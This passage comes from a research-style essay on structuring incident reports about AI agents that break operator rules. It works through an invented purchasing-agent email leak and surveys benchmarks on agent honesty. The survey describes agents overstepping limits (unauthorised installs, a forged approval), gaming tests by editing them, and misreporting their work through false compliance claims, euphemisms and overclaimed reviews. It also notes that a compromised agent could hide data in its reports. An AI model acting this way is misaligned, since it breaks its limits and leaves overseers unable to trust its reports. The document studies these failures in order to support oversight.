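The report should therefore describe what happened in one field and give the agent's explanation in another. Anyone with the mail log and the supplier list can check the statement "At 14:02 the agent sent the price list to an address that is not on the supplier list". The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also separates description from explanation, with an instruction to "avoid causal explanations" in the description of the incident and a later field for suspected causes. In their analysis, Cuadros and Maiga similarly separate the actions in the system logs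 from the agent's later account of them.

The reasoning that a model generated before it acted is harder to classify. The text belongs with the evidence, but it is a further claim that the text explains the action. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a way to test such claims. The tester changes the factor that the reasoning presented as decisive and runs the model again. If the behaviour doesn't change as the reasoning implied, the explanation is suspect. An investigator who knows the agent's version and settings could run this test, although the result of a single rerun could be due to chance.

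An explanation that the agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence. By 14:06 the purchasing agent has read the rule, so its account may be based more on the rule than on what was in its context at 14:02.

The first field needs statements on which two people with the same logs would agree, with a pointer to the log for anyone who doubts them. In the laboratory case, "the head of the lab wrote 'continué'" passes this test, but "the head of the lab gave permission" does not. A critic could object that the separation is still artificial because every description involves some interpretation, such as reading a logged click as "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues go further and suggest that, because incidents involve both humans and agents, there may be no single truth about what happened. This is a fair objection to any claim that the field contains pure fact, but the test only requires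 that the two people agree.

The explanation still has value when kept separate, since even a wrong explanation can lead an investigator to the right document. Brömme calls self-reporting by agents "useful, but insufficient", which seems about right.

### Will anyone read it?

The list of fields is now long, and people skim long forms, so a short report is better than a complete one that goes unread. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of their elements should be mandatory, and warn that the administrative burden could itself cause failures.

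Much of the burden of human incident forms is filling them in, though, and here software can do most of that. Other systems already hold the time, recipient, account, tool versions and policy version, and copying them takes almost no effort. In the example below, the agent writes only two of the 26 lines, which also limits the damage a false account can do.

The main burden of a report is reading it, and putting the most urgent fields first can reduce that. The person on call needs to know which rule was broken, what happened, what effects it had, what can be undone and what remains unknown. The other details can come later in the report, but they should still be recorded because an investigator will want them and may be unable to recover them afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* similarly proposes a short initial report with only what the reporter can reasonably provide,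 followed by linked reports as people learn more. Minor violations may never need more than the opening lines.

None of these proposals includes a test with the people who would read the reports, so the right length is a guess. After about fifty reports, an operator could check which fields had ever changed a decision and shorten the report by moving the rest to the archive.

### The completed report

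Here is the initial report on the 14:02 email, with some further invented details. A buyer had asked the agent for quotes on cartons. An approved supplier mentioned in a message that a sister company now made them, and gave the sister company's address. The message contained no hidden text and no request for a price list.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial report, opened 14:06, filed 14:08 | Reporting software |
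| Rule | PUR-07, version 3: "Email only addresses on the approved supplier list"; list dated 06:00 today | Policy store |
| What happened | The agent emailed a price list to an address that is not on the list | Mail log, supplier list |
| Times | Sent 14:02; detected 14:05; mail access suspended 14:07; end of harm unknown | Logs |
| Discovery | The agent's reasoning after it reloaded the rule; no monitor alert | Run log, monitor log |
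| Effects | The recipient's server accepted the message; the file contains 212 customer names | Mail log, file scan |
| Reversibility | The company cannot recall the message, but can ask the recipient to delete it | Operator's notes on the mail tool |
| Containment | 14:06 logs saved; 14:07 mail access suspended; nobody has contacted the recipient | Software log |
| Unknown | Who controls the address; whether anyone has opened the file | No record available |
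| Permission claimed | "Sister company of an approved supplier"; no approver named | Agent |
| Permission on record | No approval or refusal for this address | Approval system |
| Rule in context | Full text at 13:40; from 13:55 only a summary, "write to approved suppliers" | Run log |
| Agent and model | Purchasing agent, build 41; model version and settings attached | Deployment record |
| Delegation chain | Buyer to purchasing agent, 13:40 | Message history |
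| Identity | The agent's own mail account | Mail log |
| Autonomy by design | May email listed suppliers without asking | Configuration |
| Autonomy in effect | Emailed an unlisted address without asking | Run log |
| Trust boundary | Incoming mail counts as information, not as instructions | Configuration |
| Tools available | Mail, file store, supplier database | Configuration |
| Tools used | Mail and file store; no operating-system commands | Run log |
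| Data read | Supplier's message, 13:51, source of the address; price list, 14:00 | Run log |
| Data written | One sent message; no change to memory | Mail log, memory log |
| Other agents | None available, none used | Configuration, run log |
| Messages and reasoning | Saved in full, 13:40 to 14:08 | Run log |
| Agent's explanation | "I assumed the supplier's approval covered its sister company" | Agent, 14:06, unverified |
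| Suspected cause | Not yet assessed | Investigator to complete |

The agent's explanation is plausible, and the supplier's message supports part of it. But the explanation omits that the software had shortened the rule seven minutes before the email and dropped the reference to the list. An investigator could rerun the task several times with the full rule in context. If the agent checked the list and stopped, the company would have good reason to change how its software summarises rules, and other agents that use the same software might need the same change.

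The next morning, a staff member calls the supplier and learns that the sister company exists and that a clerk there opened the file but has since deleted it. These findings belong in a follow-up report. The entries from 14:08 should stay unchanged, even those that turned out to be incomplete, so that an investigator can compare the agent's first account with what people later found.

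## How the record is structured and who may read it

A report with a fixed structure is *machine-readable*, meaning that software can search, count and check it. If every report gives the broken rule in the same place and the same form, software can count how often the company's agents broke PUR-07 this year. Without that structure, a person could still easily read the report on the 14:02 email, but somebody would have to open every report to get the count. The structure also makes a report safer to share, because software can delete a customer's name from a known field much more reliably than from a paragraph.

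### The parts of a schema

A *schema* specifies which fields a report has, what each may contain and which are compulsory. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of naming rules for the data agent software emits as it runs, is a useful model. It sorts fields into required, conditionally required, recommended and opt-in. For example, software must give an error type only if the operation ended in an error. An incident schema could similarly require an approver's name only if the agent claims to have had permission.

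Some fields also have a predefined list of values. OpenTelemetry's rules require software to use a listed value if one applies and allow it to write its own otherwise. This seems sensible because nobody can list every way an agent will fail, but "misdirected email" and "wrong recipient" will count as different kinds of failure until somebody merges them.

Identifiers link related records, such as an initial report and its follow-up. A pointer gives a log's name and an entry number so that a reader can open the exact entry.

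Timestamps need a date and a time zone, but they can still be wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical challenges of reporting. If the mail server's clock were four minutes slow, its log would show the email at 13:58, two minutes before the agent opened the price list.

The JSON below shows five fields of the example report, followed by a sixth that points to the logs. JSON is a common text format that pairs names with values. The date is invented.

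```json
{
  "rule": { "id": "PUR-07", "version": 3 },
  "times": {
    "sent": "2026-09-14T14:02:00Z",
    "detected": "2026-09-14T14:05:00Z"
  },
  "discovery": "agent",
  "effects": { "customer_names": 212, "file_opened": "unknown" },
  "permission_on_record": "none",
  "evidence": ["mail-log:88213", "run-log:5127"]
}
```

A program can check the form of each report before anyone reads it if the schema requires all of these fields and restricts their values. The schema could require a whole number for the version, a full date and time for each event, and one of "agent", "monitor", "gate" or "person" for the discovery.

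| Mistake in the report | Does the schema check catch it? | What else would catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The detection time is missing | Yes | |
| The sending time reads "just after two" | Yes | |
| The discovery field reads "noticed it myself" | Yes | |
| The detection time is earlier than the sending time | Not with an ordinary JSON schema | A few lines of code |
| Mail log entry 88213 does not exist | No | A lookup in the log |
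| The file contains 2,120 names, not 212 | No | A scan of the file |
| PUR-07 is the wrong rule | No | Someone who knows the policy |
| The agent sent a second email and left it out | No | A search of the whole mail log |

A completely false report can therefore pass, and a label such as "valid" may give a hurried reader too much confidence in it.

Checking a report against a schema can cause errors, for instance if the schema leaves "unknown" off a list of permitted values. If the software returns a rejected report to the agent, the agent could change a value just to get the report accepted, so the operator should keep the rejected versions.

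### Categories or prose

VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, uses codes instead of prose to describe who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. The 14:02 email might be coded as an internal actor, a misdelivery and a loss of confidentiality. Large numbers of incidents are easier to compare when they are coded this way than when they are described in paragraphs.

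The codes leave out the most useful fact in the example report, that the software had shortened the rule before the agent acted on it. Choosing a code can also settle a question too early. VERIS distinguishes errors from misuse and counts misdelivery as an error, so whoever picks that code has decided that the agent sent the email by mistake, although the logs do not show this.

Categories make reports comparable only if different people choose the same category for the same incident. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, has nine categories. At least two fit the 14:02 email: "capability breach", for an unauthorised action, and "data leak", for exposed sensitive data. The form has a single line for the category, so two employees could easily file the same email differently. An operator could avoid this by allowing several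 categories, or by using one field for the action and another for its effect.

Codes also protect privacy. Pustozerova and colleagues cite VERIS as a framework that does this. They recommend that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use broad categories, so that each contains enough reports. If only one report combines a certain industry, country and type of harm, people in that industry may well guess which company filed it.

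Rare combinations are hard to avoid. The OECD's reporting framework, by Perset and colleagues, offers five grades of severity, seven types of harm and 14 business functions, not counting "other". Even if reporters choose only one option from each list, there are 490 possible combinations, so a database of 1,000 reports would average about two per combination. Adding the country would leave most combinations empty. A publisher can add random noise to the counts or suppress small ones, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that rare categories may then disappear. A new type of failure by agents would probably start out as a rare category.

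It seems best for each record to include codes for counting and sharing, and a short narrative for investigators. The narrative can stay inside the company.

### Four existing formats

Ideally, an operator would adopt an existing format instead of inventing one. Four existing formats could plausibly work, but none was designed for reports on an agent that broke its operator's rule.

**The OECD framework** is the only one of the four designed for incident reports. Perset and colleagues started with 88 criteria from four existing resources, among them a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information on the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and the name of the system are optional, which is reasonable for a form that anyone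 may submit, including someone who has only read about the incident. An operator should make both mandatory.

The OECD framework fits the 14:02 email poorly. It has no field for the operator's rule or for tool calls, although the reporter could attach log extracts as supporting material. The lowest severity grade is "hazard", so a harmless violation has no obvious place. The submitter can be a regulator, a user or an employee of the developer, among others, but an agent would have to choose "other". The OECD published the framework in March 2025 and planned to test it by accepting public submissions to its AI Incidents Monitor, which tracks incidents in the news. The framework defines the data format but not the form, so an operator can add fields.

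**OpenTelemetry's conventions** apply one level lower, to the logs. They cover one operation at a time, such as a call to a model, and have fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation and the model. These fields would automatically supply much of the description of the agent.

Software following these conventions records messages (including the arguments of tool calls), system instructions and tool definitions only if the operator opts in. With the default settings, the records might show that the purchasing agent was running at 14:02 but not which address it used or how the rule was worded in its context. The company would have to get the address from the mail server, and it might never recover the wording.

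The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. Wang's employer sells software that exports data in this format, so he has little reason to understate the format's maturity. Field names may still change, so a report should state which version of the conventions its logs follow.

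**The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)** gives security events from different products a common structure, so a security team could search for an agent's tool calls alongside logins and network traffic. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, represents each tool call as an "API Activity" event with a time, an actor and a severity. One of its examples also includes an ID that links the event to the wider task. The call's arguments and the agent's stated reasoning go in a block labelled "unmapped", because no standard fields exist for them. A security tool that reads only the standard fields would therefore show a call to the mail service but not the recipient. OWASP lists tracking policy violations as a feature, but none of its three examples has a field that names a rule.

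Some of this may improve. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that OCSF's version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI models and their messages. The same article, by the AWS director who led OCSF's founding, expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to ratify OCSF as an international standard by June 2026, but the text was still a draft in late August. Russia raised "critical issues" with it in a submission listed by ITU (2026), and ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposed a tenth revision to match OCSF's version 1.9.0. OCSF is open source, so anyone can use it without ratification.

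**ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard for logging events in AI systems. It covers what a system should be able to log, sets requirements, and provides an information model, all for use alongside a risk management system. An operator could use it to decide what to log, but would still need a separate format for incident reports.

Sources differ on the standard's status. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, refers to a 2026 edition, while StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists only a final draft. An operator should check the status before citing the standard in a contract. A separate European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, is further behind, with publication planned for May 2027 according to iTeh Standards'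 *prEN 18229-1*. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that both standards serve the record-keeping article of the EU's AI Act.

For now, the most practical choice is probably for the operator to use its own short schema, with pointers to logs in OpenTelemetry or OCSF format. If the operator decides to share the incident, software could copy the relevant fields into the OECD's format.

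Microsoft's toolkit also has a template for the *post-mortem*, the document that people write after they have dealt with an incident. It has a header with coded severity and category, a timeline, and free text on the root cause and on what went well or badly. It ends with a table of tasks, each with an owner and a due date, and a checklist of policy changes, including a test to prevent recurrence. The example report has no such table or checklist, so the template would make a good follow-up to it. The template's timeline starts when somebody detects the incident, so it needs an entry for what happened before then. Otherwise, the purchasing agent's timeline would start at 14:05 and omit the email itself.

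### What to keep and what to disclose

A report on a data leak can easily expose the same data again. If the agent attaches a leaked price list containing customer names and files the report in a system that 300 employees can read, it may expose those names to more people than the original leak did. But an investigator needs the file to establish whose data it contained, so the company should keep it in a restricted archive and include only a reference to it in the report.

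OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is one reason to make capturing them optional. Switching capture off protects privacy but leaves less evidence. Wang notes that the operator still decides on redaction, storage and access. A company might record full content only for tools that can do serious damage, such as mail and payments, and let few people open that content.

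How much a reader should see depends on what they will do with the report. Wei and Heim treat the choice of who receives reports as a design decision in its own right, separate from whether reporters stay anonymous. For the 14:02 email, the versions might look like this:

| Information | Investigator | Other teams in the company | Public database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:00 on 14 September | 14 September | Third quarter of 2026 |
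| Recipient | Full address | "Unlisted outside address" | Left out |
| File | The price list, in the archive | "Price list with 212 customer names" | "Personal data" |
| Person who gave the task | Name | "A buyer" | Left out |
| Rule | Full text and version | Full text and version | "Unauthorised recipient" |
| Agent's explanation | Full text | Full text, without company names | Left out |

Software should produce the shorter versions by deleting or replacing fields in the full report. If an agent rewrote the report for each audience, it could introduce errors or leave in a name that should be removed. If the software replaces names with codes computed from email addresses by a public formula, anyone who suspects a certain address can run the formula and see whether the codes match. Random codes, with the key kept in the archive, avoid this problem.

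The compulsory fields in the OECD's format include a free-text description and supporting material, which are the parts most likely to contain secrets. Somebody would have to review them before the company submitted anything.

Pustozerova and colleagues also describe ways to exploit reporting. An attacker could provoke an incident at a company that has a duty to report, hoping the report will reveal confidential information. Publishing only totals helps, but a determined competitor can get around it. Suppose a public database shows the total for a category once the category has ten reports. A competitor could file nine false reports in a rare category, see the total appear, and learn that somebody else has reported a real incident of that type.

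The agent that writes the report is another weak point. Someone who has compromised it could make it hide confidential data in innocent-looking text, and longer reports offer more room for this. Strictly limiting the length of the agent's explanation would reduce that room, as would having software fill in the other fields. A similar risk arises when a second agent summarises incoming reports, because it also reads any hidden instructions in a supplier's message that a report quotes. The quotation should be kept in the archive, where the summarising agent can't access it.

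Experts have raised most of these attacks only as possibilities, and nobody has documented them against reports by agents. An operator could also overreact and disclose too little for anyone else to learn from the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that companies may report less if they fear exposing trade secrets. They cite European aviation as a more encouraging example, where the law combines compulsory reporting with the removal of identifying details and non-punitive treatment of the reporter. An agent doesn't need that protection, but the buyer who gave it the task might, because buyers who expect to be named in every report have a reason to keep quiet about violations that only they have seen.

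## How often agents disclose their own violations

An operator can't count on an agent to admit a breach within minutes, as the purchasing agent did in the invented example. Four recent experiments examined agents that had broken a rule, cheated on a test, run into a security problem or left work unfinished. Overall, the agents disclosed the problem in about 20% to 38% of cases, although some models almost always did and others almost never. In each experiment, the agent gave its account in its ordinary final message to the user, not in an incident form.

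### The act and the account

An agent can admit to breaking a rule, and it can misreport what it did even when it followed every rule. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 596 agent runs, labels these two failures separately. An agent exceeds its authorisation if it books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison, and it misreports if it tells the user an email was sent when the mail tool returned an error.

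An operator needs to know both how often an agent breaks a rule and how often it misreports those violations, because multiplying the two rates gives the share of episodes that end in a misreported violation. *The Agent Knew* tested four open-weight models on tasks where a single fact decides whether an action is allowed. After reading that fact, Google's Gemma 4 broke the rule in 13% of episodes, and 5% of its reports on these violations were false. Meta's Muse Glimmer broke the rule in only 3% of episodes, but 71% of its reports on these violations were false. Misreported violations therefore occurred in about 2.1% of Muse Glimmer's episodes, roughly three times Gemma's rate of 0.7%.

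An account of a violation can take five forms, adapted here from the categories in *Unfinished-Bench*:

| Type | Definition | What the purchasing agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | States the action and that it broke a rule | "I emailed the price list to an unlisted address, which breaks PUR-07" |
| Justified disclosure | Admits the violation and gives a reason for it | "I broke PUR-07 because an approved supplier had vouched for the address" |
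| Euphemism | Describes the action without calling it a violation | "I sent the price list to the supplier's sister company" |
| Omission | Leaves the violation out | "I asked for quotes on cartons" |
| False report | Contradicts the log, typically by claiming compliance | "I emailed only approved suppliers" |

The labels describe a report's text rather than the agent's motive, since an agent that never realized the rule applied to the email could write the euphemism sincerely. Justified disclosure is almost as useful to an operator as full disclosure, because the operator still learns of the violation and can judge the excuse.

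Some reports are hard to classify. In one run of *Unfinished-Bench*, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The procedure allowed a bypass only for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. The agent used the bypass anyway and reported that it had done so "as per the documentation". A lenient reader might call this a euphemism because the report names the action, but the agent also claimed to have followed the procedure.

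### Breaking a workplace rule

*Unfinished-Bench* offers the most direct evidence on policy violations. It tested 12 open-weight models on 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations. In each scenario, a user hands over a routine task and leaves. The agent can finish the task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that lacks an approval. The rule appears in an internal document or in the user's instructions.

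The researchers ran each task with and without pressure to finish. To apply pressure, they told the agent to finish the task and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. Code checked the tools' audit logs and the final state of the system for violations, so nothing the agent wrote could affect the result. Under pressure, agents broke rules written in documents in 43.6% of runs and rules stated by the user in 8.5%.

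Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified the agents' final reports on 178 violations. The table shows the combined results for the six models that often broke rules in documents and the six that rarely did.

| Type of report | Models with many violations | Models with few violations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Justified disclosure | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Euphemism | 44 | 5 | 49 |
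| Omission | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| False report | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Total | 119 | 59 | 178 |

Each of the six models with many violations disclosed them, with or without a justification, in only 1 to 9 of its 19 or 20 reports. Each of the other six disclosed theirs in most of its reports. The models rarely omitted a violation outright, and much more often claimed compliance or described the forbidden action blandly.

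The agents disclosed 67 of the 178 violations, or 38%. This figure is probably too high, because the six models with many violations committed about 91% of all violations under pressure but supplied only two-thirds of the classified reports. Weighting these six models and the others by their shares of the violations lowers the disclosure rate to about 25%.

The samples for individual models are small. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10 reports, but its true rate could still be as high as 30%. GLM 5.3 wrote only one report, which is too few to judge how often it makes false claims. The sample also covers only tasks on which a model broke the rule under pressure but followed it without pressure. Agents that break rules without pressure might report differently.

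The classification is another source of error. Claude labelled 21 runs twice and chose the same type of report both times in 18 of them. The labels are reasonably consistent, but some could still be wrong because Claude may have made the same mistake both times.

All four models from *The Agent Knew* also appear in *Unfinished-Bench*, so it is possible to compare how often each gave a false report after a violation:

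| Model | *Unfinished-Bench* | *The Agent Knew* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 60% (12 of 20) | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% (9 of 20) | 7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 63% (12 of 19) | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% (0 of 10) | 46% |

Only Muse Glimmer's results are similar on both benchmarks. The benchmarks use different tasks and somewhat different definitions of a false report, and only one put the agents under pressure to finish, but chance can hardly explain a drop from 60% to 5%. Honest reporting seems to depend heavily on the situation, so operators can't assume that a model will be as honest at work as it was on one benchmark.

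### Problems that the agents had recognised

An agent may fail to report a problem because it never recognised it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with what they wrote while working. Fifteen open-weight and proprietary models were given a routine data task in a folder containing a planted file. Ordinary commands could cause the file to run unwanted code, and a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded file changes to show when this happened.

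The code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 46 of those 62, the agent's text expressed awareness of a risk at some point, and in 28 it identified the exact mechanism. Only 13 final reports mentioned the issue, so in at least 33 trials the agent raised a risk in its working text and left it out of its report.

In three of the 13 reports, the agent also denied that the code had run, although the monitor had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times. Yang and colleagues count these reports as disclosures because they mention the issue, but an operator would probably want to exclude them, which leaves 10 of 62.

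The folder was also an unreliable check on the report. The planted code left a marker file whenever it ran, but in ten trials the agent had deleted or overwritten the file by the end. At least one agent overwrote it with a summary of the task, which looks more like carelessness than concealment.

The 21% disclosure rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 33%. The real uncertainty is larger, because each model contributed up to six of the 62 trials. The agents had not knowingly broken an explicit rule, and some may have left out the security problem because it seemed irrelevant to the user's one-sentence request, which was about data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra avoided running the code in all six of its trials, so the experiment does not show how it reports such an event.

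In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) found a similar gap on programming tasks. They told five models to write code to a specification, not to modify the tests, and that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. One of the five tests for each task contradicted the specification, so an honest solution had to fail it. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test.

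Two Claude models never cheated in the main experiment of 600 episodes. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. Asking the models beforehand would have been a poor way to predict their cheating, since GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut when the researchers described workplace dilemmas and asked what it would do.

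### Unfinished work

An agent that skips part of a task also has something awkward to report, though it may not have violated a policy. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied this with a larger sample in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They tested eight proprietary models, each running in its developer's own command-line software, and four open-weight models.

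The agents reviewed sets of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. The prompt asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so agents did not have to raise gaps in coverage unprompted.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. They admitted this in only 152 of those runs (19.6%), claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%), and did not mention the unread files in 213 (27.5%). The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

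The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, and in one it did not mention that the review was incomplete. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it omitted that the review was incomplete. An operator who checked only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

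Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, agents that the main agent starts and gives part of the work. Requiring them increased the share of complete reviews. But when a review with subagents was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This is worrying when agents delegate, because the agent that reports to the user may not have done the work itself.

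*Unfinished-Bench* tests only open-weight models, but the file reviews give little reason to assume that proprietary models report violations more honestly. In those reviews, the four open-weight models gave misleading reports on 65% to 85% of incomplete runs, well within the range of the proprietary models. However, leaving a file unread is different from breaking a rule on purpose, and the proprietary models have not had the same test on workplace rules.

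The rates for file reviews may be unusually high. Smyth and colleagues developed their five scenarios mainly through trial runs with Claude Opus, and made the sets of files large and complicated because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### What ordinary reports leave out

Even an honest report leaves out most of what an agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 real programming sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, while the typical report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

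If agents chose at random which actions to mention, they would leave out a violation about ten times in eleven. They don't choose at random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often they omit violations. But it shows that an omission can be innocent, and that operators who want to hear about violations have to ask for them. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's work, so an incomplete report is weak evidence that the work needs changing.

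The researchers also sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. When an agent had followed its plan, its report matched the log fairly well. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more closely the reported sequence followed the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions).

A purchasing agent that planned to email two approved suppliers and then also wrote to the sister company might similarly report only what it had planned. The study cannot confirm this, because its broad categories would count all three emails as the same type of action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also stress that the pattern does not show intent. A model might use the plan as an outline for its summary.

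The researchers' attempt to measure false claims failed. They had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, but the researchers accepted only 36%. In one claim they rejected, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers drew no conclusion from their overall rate of unsupported claims. The gap between the model's verdicts and theirs is a reason for caution about other studies that use language models as judges, although a different model given a clearer question may do better.

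Sometimes the response format prevents an agent from disclosing anything. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examined conflicts between a user's stored preferences and the instructions for a task. In 876 of the 887 runs where the model resolved the conflict by calling a tool, it produced no text besides the tool call. The paper attributes this to the response format rather than a decision to withhold an explanation.

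*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents 200 tasks with broken tools or impossible instructions, and some agents guessed results or fabricated files. Loosening the format requirements and telling agents not to deceive substantially reduced this behaviour, but a significant amount remained.

### An installation described as a technical problem

An agent's account can also change outside an experiment, as it did in the laboratory incident at the University of Cincinnati. The head of the lab noticed the agent installing software despite the order to stand down and told it to stop. The agent then admitted the error and said it had mistaken "continué" for permission.

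About 18 hours later, the agent sent the oversight agent an unprompted message blaming a missing component. According to the logs Cuadros and Maiga published, the agent wrote that it had "attempted" to install the add-ons but "the process failed", and it asked for a secure way to manage such components.

This message is mostly a euphemism, because it describes a forbidden installation as a technical problem. It is also partly false, because the add-ons had installed successfully and only the later steps, setting up authentication and installing another component, had failed. The message omitted the order, the admission and the overwritten registry. An oversight agent that relied on it might have tried to supply the missing component.

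The agent had already accepted that it lacked permission, so a misunderstanding of the order does not easily explain the message. The agent may have forgotten the order, but it is unclear whether the conversation with the head of the lab was still in its context 18 hours later.

How people asked also seems to have mattered. The agent admitted the violation when the head of the lab confronted it, and again in the structured debrief, but not when it wrote unprompted. The debrief may not be a reliable guide to the cause, though, because the head of the lab had already told the agent that it had acted without approval, and a model may readily produce a confession that fits the questioner's view. The agent also said in the debrief that it had engaged in "motivated reasoning", which no log can confirm.

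### Deception, poor recall or a misread policy

An agent's account can be bad for at least three reasons besides brevity and format. The agent may have misread the policy and not classified its action as a violation. It may have recalled the run poorly because the relevant text was no longer in its context or because it overlooked that text. Or it may have had the correct information and still given a misleading account, which is what *deception* means here, whether or not the agent had a human-like intention. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intention by checking only whether a claim contradicts the agent's own record.

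An agent that stated a rule correctly before breaking it probably did not misread the policy. In *Unfinished-Bench*, 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure came after the rule had appeared in the agent's context. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

Some agents may still have applied the policy wrongly. In 30% of the classified violations, one of the agent's stated reasons was that an exception applied. In 37 of the 178 cases, the agent violated the policy by running a command as a test or by mistake. An agent that used a euphemism for such a violation could have believed its own description.

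Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and cheating stopped in all 280 episodes, even among models that had cheated before. This suggests that unclear priorities caused much of the cheating, and an operator should try clarifying a rule before concluding that an agent is defiant. But unclear priorities do not explain why agents did not disclose their cheating, because an agent that recognises a conflict can mention it however it resolves it.

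If agents write false reports because they recall events poorly, showing them the true log first should reduce the false reports. *The Agent Knew* tested this after violations in which the agent had acted first and then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted. False reports fell only from 80% to 71%, so poor recall can explain at most a small part of them.

That result may not hold for longer runs. The median run under pressure in *Unfinished-Bench* had 41 tool calls. When the context grew long, the software replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary but kept the user's original task. The summary could have left out a rule that the agent had read in a document. The study established that the agents had seen the rule before they acted, but not that it was still in context when they wrote their reports.

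In the file reviews, Smyth and colleagues made sure that all the files fit into each model's context. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that had read nearly everything might have lost track of one file, but that wouldn't explain the false claims by agents that had read so little.

Deception is most plausible when an agent invents an event that makes its action look permitted. In *Unfinished-Bench*, for example, an agent forged an approval from a chief financial officer and used it in its final report. No real approval existed, so the agent could not have been misremembering one.

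The three denials in the planted-file experiment may have been honest mistakes. The code ran as a side effect of ordinary commands, so an agent could have recognised the danger and wrongly concluded that it had avoided it. The counts of 2, 6 and 19 executions show that the reports were false, but not that the agents noticed any of the executions.

A finding on proprietary models is similarly ambiguous. *The Agent Knew* analysed 894 changes that four models from 2025 made to records in simulated customer service. Before 26% of the 227 forbidden changes, the agents told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, for example that the customer had booked within the past 24 hours. The agents never did this before any of the 667 permitted changes.

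The agents may have lied only when they needed an excuse, but honest mistakes could produce the same pattern. An agent that misreads a booking date may make a forbidden change because of the mistake, then sincerely give the customer the wrong date. A permitted change requires no such mistake, because the true facts already justify it. To tell lies from mistakes, an investigator would have to check whether the agent's earlier reasoning contained the correct date.

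An investigator could run a similar check on a purchasing agent that falsely reported "I emailed only approved suppliers" by putting the full rule, the supplier list and the mail log entry into its context and asking for a new report. If the agent then disclosed the violation, it had probably misread or failed to recall something the first time. If it repeated the false claim in several reruns, those explanations would be much less plausible.

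## Ways to get truthful reports from agents

In *The Agent Knew*, showing agents the true log before they reported did little to reduce false reports. Other methods change how the operator asks for the report, train the model to admit violations, check each claim afterwards, or prevent the violation so that there is nothing to misreport.

### Asking for a fixed format

Changing how the report is requested is the easiest method, because an operator can do it with any model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing. Each model saw the user's request and the failure, then wrote a reply. The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose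 the problem. The third, an "evidence contract", required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People judged all 3,600 replies.

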